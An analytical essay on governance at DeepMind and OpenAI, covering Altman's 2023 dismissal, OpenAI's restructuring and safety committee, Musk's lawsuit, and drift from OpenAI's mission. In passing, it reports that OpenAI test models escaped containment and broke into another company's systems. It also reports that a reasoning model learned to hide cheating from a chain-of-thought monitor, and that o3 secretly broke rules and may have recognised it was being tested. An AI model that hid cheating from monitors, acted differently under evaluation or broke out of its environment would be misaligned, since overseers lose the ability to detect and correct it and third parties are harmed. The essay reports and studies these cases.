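DeepMind's founders tried for years to get the legal independence that OpenAI's non-profit had from the start. OpenAI's board used that independence to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build AGI, which Hassabis has described as a 20-year project. As part of the sale, they asked Google to promise to keep their technology out of weapons and surveillance and to set up an ethics board.

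Hal Hodson reported in "DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence" (*1843*, 2019) that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under the agreement, the ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built, rather than Google. But the companies kept the text and the board's membership secret, so outsiders could not check whether Google was honoring the agreement.

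The board seems to have done very little. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), it met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Google then let it lapse. Musk attended the meeting and a few months later helped found OpenAI as a competitor.

DeepMind's leaders then tried to change the laboratory's ownership. Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One idea was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a form many British charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum towards its debts if it closes. The change would have made DeepMind close to a non-profit laboratory.

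Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021. DeepMind was in a much weaker bargaining position. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but its £826 million of revenue came from other parts of Alphabet. The founders could threaten to resign, but they had no other funder ready to pay bills of that size and no right to take the laboratory with them.

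Google also had a reasonable case for keeping control. It had paid for seven years of research that earned almost nothing from outside customers, and few owners would give up control after that. DeepMind called the partnership extremely successful. In 2020, DeepMind's researchers used Google's money and chips to build a version of AlphaFold that could accurately predict the shapes of most proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2024.

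DeepMind became even less separate from Google after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain to speed up work on what became the Gemini models. Hassabis took charge of the combined group, which gave him more influence over Google's products but also tied his laboratory more closely to them. By 2025 the group was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months if they might help competitors, according to the *Financial Times*.

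The promise about weapons lasted longer than the ethics board, but it ended too. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, *Time* reported. In February 2025, Google revised its published principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

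He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, since the world changed a lot between 2014 and 2025. But a promise between a company and the founders it employs is easy to abandon once both sides want to. DeepMind's staff objected but had no way to enforce the promise.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had legal power over their laboratory. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, removed him from the board, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said Altman was dismissed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Three of the four were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI, and the fourth was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

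Tasha McCauley, one of the four, explained the decision when she testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure depended on the chief executive keeping the directors informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his own concerns for roughly a year.

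Altman denied deceiving anyone. He told the court that he felt bad about the misunderstandings but had only been trying "to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

The board lost control of events over a weekend. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned on the Friday. By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday, the directors appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November.

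Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their equity at a valuation of $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. At that price, a claim on 0.001% of the company was worth $860,000. Many employees also admired Altman, and the board gave them very little explanation for dismissing him. Some feared retaliation if they did not support him, according to Helen Toner, another of the four directors.

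The board had difficulty keeping allies, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors had made her interim chief executive, but she signed the letter calling for them to resign. She later testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

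Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers, had a licence to its models, and could afford to employ nearly everyone who left. This undermined the directors' strongest threat, which was to let the company collapse. According to *The New York Times*, Toner told OpenAI's executives that letting this happen could be consistent with the company's mission. Her reading of the purpose clause was defensible, since a charity's directors must serve its purpose even if the organisation closes. But if the company had collapsed, much of its research would have moved to Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no power over it.

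Altman's conditions for returning included replacing the board. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer also questioned Altman about having a new board vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman did not immediately regain his seat, and he agreed to an investigation.

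The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the old board for acting quickly, without warning important people or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances were not the reason for the dismissal.

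Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The two accounts can be reconciled, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive reports can't judge whether the company is developing AI too fast, even if it has no particular complaint about the pace.

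If the directors had published their evidence on the first day and agreed on a successor with the senior staff beforehand, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But the directors would still have faced a wealthy partner that had a licence to the models and could offer the employees jobs.

A similar confrontation would now cost the charity more. If dismissing a chief executive reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion would shrink by about $40 billion, leaving it less to give away. Its directors might decide that the dismissal was worth it, but the directors in 2023 did not have to consider a loss that large.

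### From the first restructuring plan to the final terms

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI published its plan to end the non-profit's control of the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, OpenAI meant to hand its charitable obligations to a large foundation and answer to private investors.

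OpenAI's investors had set deadlines for it to restructure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These commercial deadlines applied to OpenAI's legal form rather than its research.

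In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors tried to raise the price of the assets the non-profit controlled by offering $97.4 billion for them, and OpenAI's board refused. In April, former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their objections to the plan, and the campaigners at Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The attorneys general probably had more influence, because OpenAI could ignore an open letter but needed some assurance that they would not sue to stop the deal. Lawyers for the two states had argued that the company's public mission must survive the restructuring, according to the Inquirer. Delaware hired a New York law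 firm and the investment bank Moelis to help it negotiate. Its attorney general's office told the Inquirer that states seldom intervene in a company's charter like this, and that when they do, the case usually involves a non-profit hospital.

SoftBank's deadline may have strengthened the officials' position, since every month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion. The officials only had to make a lawsuit look likely enough to hold up the deal, even if they would not have won it.

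The parties spent the next few months settling how much the charity would get. In September, Taylor (2025) said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. When OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, the Foundation's 26 percent of the company was worth about $130 billion.

Both states presented the outcome as a success. California had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026) still considered the restructuring "a major loss for the public", because the non-profit had given up its direct control and the profit cap. But the final terms were much better for the charity than those of December 2024,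 and the attorneys general deserve much of the credit.

### The first year under the new rules

The best evidence that the new rules have affected OpenAI's behaviour comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had resisted.

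Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee, though a committee that can delay products without a dispute is better than one that never tries. Delaying each release by three days to finish a test would be useful but modest work. Holding back a major model for three months would be strong evidence that the Foundation can put safety ahead of revenue. The committee existed for more than a year before the recapitalisation, so one or both delays may have come before the new rules.

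Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough staff support. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into another company's systems. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier containment failures. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's internal investigation, and California's attorney general opened a separate one.

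#### A document that was out of date

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further without stronger safeguards. OpenAI promised to consider updating it at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 the company had not updated it for 17 months. The framework did not include the Safety and Security Committee's new power to stop a release, and it left the safeguards for the most dangerous category of model to be written later.

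In August, OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached that category because of its hacking abilities. The company paused some of Astra's training and testing until it had better security, and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause shows that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, but it's unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision.

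OpenAI also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The California law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of this kind of policy. According to Not For Private Gain, several commitments in the older document are missing from the newer one, including one to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous category. OpenAI could therefore break those commitments without facing that fine. Even where the fine applies, $1 million is small for a company that raised $122 billion in March.

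#### Two independent directors out of eleven

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement with California, all but one of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. It counted six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, D'Angelo runs a company that is a large customer of OpenAI, and Taylor's company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial firms that buy OpenAI's products.

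On 9 September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, to its board but not to the company's. This met the requirement for the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. The campaign website OpenAI Report Card called it a last-minute appointment that did the bare minimum, although by the website's own count the deadline was still six weeks away.

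Christiano is a leading researcher on controlling advanced AI and can judge technical claims that most directors have to take on trust. But he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority of the eleven directors, and all four would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board. Their influence depends mainly on persuading other directors, or on the committee's separate power over releases.

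Report Card also objects to the directors' personal investments. It cites court documents about a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, and Report Card calls such deals self-dealing. The shareholdings create a clear conflict of interest, but showing that OpenAI paid too much would require comparing the terms with other suppliers' offers.

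Selling new shares has begun to dilute the Foundation as well. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of the $122 billion raised in March 2026 paid for new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 ≈ 22.3%

where $852 billion is the company's value after the investment. It would now take about 86 percent of the other ordinary shares to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, compared with 90 percent before. The change is small, but OpenAI will probably need to sell more shares.

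#### OpenAI's answers and the missing report

OpenAI denied a watchdog's claim that it had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. After the July incident, it asked California's governor to strengthen the law with independent audits and controls for shutting models down. Taylor testified that the company was responsible for research and safety, and the Foundation for making grants. Not For Private Gain found this worrying because the agreements also make the Foundation responsible for overseeing safety.

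OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's record in September, about a month before the first anniversary. The campaigners want the report to explain how the company defines a safety issue, what the committee did before and after the July incident, and how directors handle their duties to both boards.

Some financial information became public in early December. The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About a sixth of that, $26.8 billion, was in rights to shares rather than equity. If these rights are the Foundation's warrant, it has a large financial interest in fast growth. The figures don't show whether it has ever acted on that interest.

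### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a company for their own benefit. He sued them for breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of money given for a charitable purpose, and for unjust enrichment. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them.

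Elon Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board, and the for-profit structure undone. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

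OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever and that Musk's gifts came without conditions. Its lawyers said it had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk had wanted control for himself and had sued only after starting a rival, xAI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted that control to pass to his children when he died.

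The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, so the jury had to consider whether the harm he alleged, and his reasons to know about it, dated from before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment removed the limits on investors' profits, although OpenAI formally kept a cap until 2025.

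On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said the evidence showed that OpenAI was still a mission-driven non-profit. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality". The verdict that Musk sued too late doesn't establish that OpenAI did nothing wrong. Savitt is right, though, that deadlines for lawsuits have a serious purpose, since OpenAI's investors and staff had relied on its structure for years.

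Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The appeal may be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if Musk won, he would probably need another trial to get an answer about the mission.

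The time limit is a particular problem for donors to long-term research, because a laboratory can move away from its purpose very slowly. Suppose a donor funds a 20-year programme, and each year the managers move a tenth of its remaining researchers to product work. After three years the programme still has 73 percent of its original researchers, and a lawsuit would look premature. After eight years it has 43 percent, and the laboratory can argue that the donor should have noticed much earlier.

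A donor can reduce this risk by writing a minimum number of researchers into the gift's terms and asking for a count every year, so that each shortfall would have a clear date. State officials also have more time to sue than donors. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue the people in charge of a charity's assets.

Musk's lawsuit was still useful to people who want to know how OpenAI works. Without it, the public might never have read Brockman's notes, heard former directors explain the dismissal under oath, or learned of the safety committee's two formal delays.

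### Which protections changed a decision

The intervention by the attorneys general was the clearest success, and the safety committee also achieved some results. The evidence that the other protections worked is weaker.

| Protection | When it was tested | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | From 2015 | None that is publicly known |
| The OpenAI board's power to dismiss the chief executive | November 2023 | Altman left for five days; his return cost most of the directors their seats |
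| State oversight of charitable assets | December 2024 to October 2025 | OpenAI dropped its plan to end non-profit control |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The 2025 recapitalisation | OpenAI replaced it before it had limited anyone's profits |
| The safety committee's power over releases | Dates undisclosed | At least two delays of unknown length |
| The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety | Since October 2025 | Unknown |
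| A donor's lawsuit | 2024 to 2026 | No court order, but a great deal of disclosure |

Unlike the directors of 2023, the attorneys general did not need OpenAI's staff, money or computers, could not be replaced by anyone at the company, and intervened when OpenAI needed their cooperation by a certain date. This suggests that state oversight is strongest just before a large transaction. It is likely to be weaker in an ordinary year, when a company has no deal to lose and an official has thousands of other charities to watch.

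The safety committee is harder to assess because so much about it is private. For each delay, OpenAI could publish the date, the length, the committee's reason and what the company changed before release, leaving out details that would help hackers. If it also published how many people work for the committee and how soon they hear about serious incidents, outsiders could tell whether the committee is finding problems itself or approving what the company's staff have already decided.

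To learn whether the mission-only rule matters, outsiders would need at least one example of a decision that cost OpenAI money and that its directors would have made differently under ordinary company law. The best evidence would be minutes of the meeting where the directors made the decision, which the attorneys general could ask to see even if OpenAI did not publish them.

Selling shares to the public could require OpenAI to disclose some of this information. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a sale in June 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief told staff in August to expect the sale in 2027 or sooner. A prospectus would have to describe the Foundation's special shares and the directors' conflicts of interest, but not how many researchers OpenAI had moved from long-term projects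 to its next product.

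## How OpenAI's research compares with its stated mission

Outsiders can get a rough picture of what OpenAI has studied since 2016 from its tax returns, papers and former employees, and compare that with what it said it would study, though OpenAI doesn't publish how many researchers it has moved from long-term projects to products.

### Telling mission drift from a change of mind

A laboratory can change its research completely while keeping the same purpose. A fair comparison therefore has two steps:

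1. Compare what the laboratory says it is for with its projects, its staff, the compute each project gets, and its publications.
2. For each big change, ask whether it followed a research finding or a change in money or competition.

Mission drift is a change in what an organisation does that its stated purpose does not justify. Suppose a charity that wants to cure a disease stops work on a vaccine. If it stops because a trial has shown that the vaccine doesn't work, it has dropped a bad method and kept its purpose. If the vaccine was going well but the charity switched to a skin cream because a company offered more money, that suggests mission drift. It isn't proof, because the skin cream might pay for the vaccine later.

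Findings in AI research often have financial consequences. Researchers who discover that bigger models work better, for example, also have a new reason to want billions of dollars. Managers may also prefer to give scientific reasons for commercial decisions.

A laboratory can drift from its mission even when every project rests on a real finding. Suppose its researchers make ten promising discoveries, five of which could lead to products, and its managers fund four of those five but only one of the others. Each funded project has a good scientific justification, but the managers have mostly chosen by commercial value. An outsider would have to know which projects the managers turned down to notice this, and laboratories rarely publish that.

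### The mission on OpenAI's tax returns

American charities describe their mission every year on a public tax return, which the IRS can use to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission descriptions in OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI's goal is to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; it wants to help the world build safe AI and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" |
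| 2018 | Drops the passage on sharing plans and building AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Benefits "humanity" instead of "humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and to develop and deploy safe AI itself instead of helping the world do so |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except a commitment to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

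OpenAI's 2024 tax return became public in November 2025, a month after the restructuring. It was the first to mention neither safety nor freedom from the need for financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, describes "safely" as part of every earlier tax return, but OpenAI added that word only in 2022. Before then it had written about "safe AI technology". There were also six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not the six given in the title.

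Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how non-profits answer to the public, noticed the cut. He wrote that it signalled OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety, and that its boards would be hard to hold to account for a goal no longer in their mission. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

OpenAI has a reasonable point, because the short version of its mission wasn't new. Its charter had included almost the same sentence since April 2018, and still commits OpenAI to building AGI safely. For about six years, the mission OpenAI reported to the tax authority was longer than the one it gave the public.

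OpenAI's longer mission statement had become inaccurate. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the charity still called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although by the end of that year Microsoft had invested $10 billion and OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions. Deleting the phrase made later returns more accurate, but it also removed a promise that critics could quote.

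The dates don't show why OpenAI removed the passage on openness, because both commercial funding and a safety concern came before it signed the 2018 return. Civic Intelligence dates the signing to 15 November 2019. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft. It had also spent nine months worrying about misuse of its language model GPT-2, and had released the full version only ten days earlier. The returns show what OpenAI was willing to promise, but they are a poor guide to when its research changed.

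### The four goals of 2016

OpenAI (2016) set itself four technical goals in June 2016, six months after its launch.

| Goal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Measure progress with one test that covers games, robotics and language | OpenAI released Universe, a collection of games and websites for testing AI, that December, but soon abandoned it |
| Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework | A robot hand solved a Rubik's cube in 2019; OpenAI closed the robotics team about a year later and started a new one in 2024 |
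| Build an agent that can follow complex instructions in ordinary language and ask about anything unclear | ChatGPT and later models do this |
| Train a single agent to play a wide variety of games | OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, but could play nothing else |

OpenAI fully achieved only the language goal. This was a surprise, since it had written in 2016 that there were no promising algorithms for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document.

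*Special projects*, by Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, soon added further ideas: a program that could win online programming competitions, AI defences against hackers who use AI, and a huge simulation where many agents would live for a long time and invent language. OpenAI did well on the programming goal. In 2025 its models solved all 12 problems set for the finalists of the main international programming contest for university teams. These were general reasoning models developed from OpenAI's language research, so that research had absorbed what was proposed as a separate project.

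Not every goal OpenAI abandoned should count as a broken promise. It had warned that the details might change, and had said the projects were meant to produce general learning methods as well as solve particular problems. It also said that "a significant fraction" of its research effort was going into fundamental research, but it gave no figure, so nobody can check whether that fraction later shrank.

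Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, said in 2021 that OpenAI had closed the team because AI was improving fastest where data was plentiful, and robots produce very little. The team had trained its robot hand almost entirely in simulation, and the hand still failed on four out of five of the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles. Zaremba's reason concerned research, and the success of language models suggests that he was right. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it had begun selling access to GPT-3 a few months before it closed the team, and the robot hand had no customers.

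### Was scale a research finding?

OpenAI's general defence is that it discovered the importance of scale, meaning larger models trained with more compute, and that only a business could pay for it. The founders' emails from 2017 support the first claim. The charity's accounts are better evidence than the emails because they were not written to persuade anyone.

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists the charity's spending and salaries. OpenAI had no investors in these three years.

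| Year | Total spending | Salaries | Salaries as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $6.7 million | 59% |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $14.6 million | 51% |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $13.2 million | 26% |

OpenAI's spending on everything except salaries rose from $4.6 million to $38.4 million. Much of the increase was probably for compute, since *Timeline of OpenAI* puts the cloud computing bill at $7.9 million in 2017 alone. OpenAI was therefore already shifting its spending from staff to compute when it depended on donations.

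Its researchers later measured what the machines bought. In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When they used compute efficiently, they found roughly that

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. The pattern held over a very wide range of compute, so researchers could estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it. DeepMind's researchers corrected part of this in 2022. They agreed that more compute helped, but showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

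The benefits of scale were real, and other laboratories confirmed them. However, Kaplan and his colleagues published their paper ten months after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm. The paper confirmed a bet on scale that OpenAI had already made, based on earlier experiments and Sutskever's judgement.

OpenAI also sometimes uses the finding to justify more than it supports. The finding explains why a laboratory that wants capable AI would give up work on robots and games for language models, but it is not a reason to keep the results secret or to give safety researchers fewer chips.

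### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI's founders never intended to share everything forever. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk in an email that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing helped with recruiting in the meantime. Musk agreed. Two months later, according to *Timeline of OpenAI*, Musk approved an answer for a *Wired* article saying that OpenAI was sharing all its research for now but might eventually withhold dangerous technology. OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 did not include this warning.

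OpenAI then became more secretive with almost every major model:

- **GPT (2018):** it published the method and the trained model.
- **GPT-2 (2019):** it released the model in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text.
- **GPT-3 (2020):** it described the model in a long paper but sold access and kept the weights.
- **GPT-4 (2023):** it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training method.

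In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons for its secrecy about the model. Sutskever told *The Verge* at the time that competition mattered more, though he expected this to change. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

OpenAI's retreat from openness is the clearest case in its history of drift from its mission. It had told the tax authority that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said it stopped mainly because of competition. There is a reasonable argument that publishing how to build a powerful model would help careless developers, but that was not the main reason he gave.

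OpenAI went against this trend in August 2025, when it released the weights of two reasoning models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It did not release their training data.

### The promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The team would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It aimed to solve the main technical problems in that time, so even OpenAI's most ambitious safety project was too short to count as long-horizon research.

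*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI's quarterly budgets never gave it close to 20 percent. They also said executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in OpenAI if they spoke openly. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

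One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The choice makes an enormous difference, especially because the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute tripled every year, an assumption for illustration, the team's share of the total would have been:

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
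| A fifth of the July 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| A fifth in total, in equal yearly parts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| A fifth in total, nearly all of it in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still given the team less than 1 percent of its compute by the fourth year. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. If it had planned to provide nearly all of the promised compute at the end, it had not technically broken the promise at that point, but there was no longer a team to receive the rest.

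In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a small model, similar to GPT-2, supervised the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

#### Why the team lost out

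Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and argued for rigorous testing of each new model and "a very tight feedback loop". According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about future ones. This is a serious view about research, which many safety researchers share and which matches Manso's advice on prompt feedback.

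Altman and Brockman's argument is less convincing as an explanation because the team was short of compute before they made it. No published result had shown that its approach was hopeless, either. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence within four months.

Office politics may also have contributed to the shortage. Five sources told Kahn that it got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. A team can therefore lose resources because its leader lost a power struggle, rather than because of a research finding or pressure from investors. The shortage still fits the definition of mission drift, because nothing in OpenAI's purpose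 justified it.

OpenAI said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. That could help their work, because safety methods are more useful if the people building the models adopt them. But Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority under the new arrangement. The move also made the promise harder to check. That summer Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts could include tests of the next product, which OpenAI would have had to run anyway.

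### Safety and basic research since 2024

OpenAI closed two more teams whose names suggested long-term work. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. The group's leader, Miles Brundage, left partly because he wanted to publish more freely. In February 2026, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members and was less than a year and a half old. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine.

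OpenAI lost little research when it closed its Mission Alignment team, which existed largely to explain the mission to employees and the public. The closure is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI's research has departed from its mission than the team's name suggests.

OpenAI has published useful safety research. In March 2025 its researchers reported on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. A second model that read this text caught far more cheating than one that saw only the reasoning model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the reasoning model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

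In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced how often the model o3 secretly broke its rules, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

Both projects were about the reasoning models OpenAI was already selling, and neither took ten years. They suggest that OpenAI still does safety research but prefers questions it can answer quickly. OpenAI has also been slower to use its findings than to publish them. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests involved, as Not For Private Gain points out.

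#### The dispute over long-term work

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior researchers were leaving as a result. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, had left in January after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. He had reportedly asked for more compute and staff to study how models could keep learning after training. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with his approach and thought the existing line of research was more promising.

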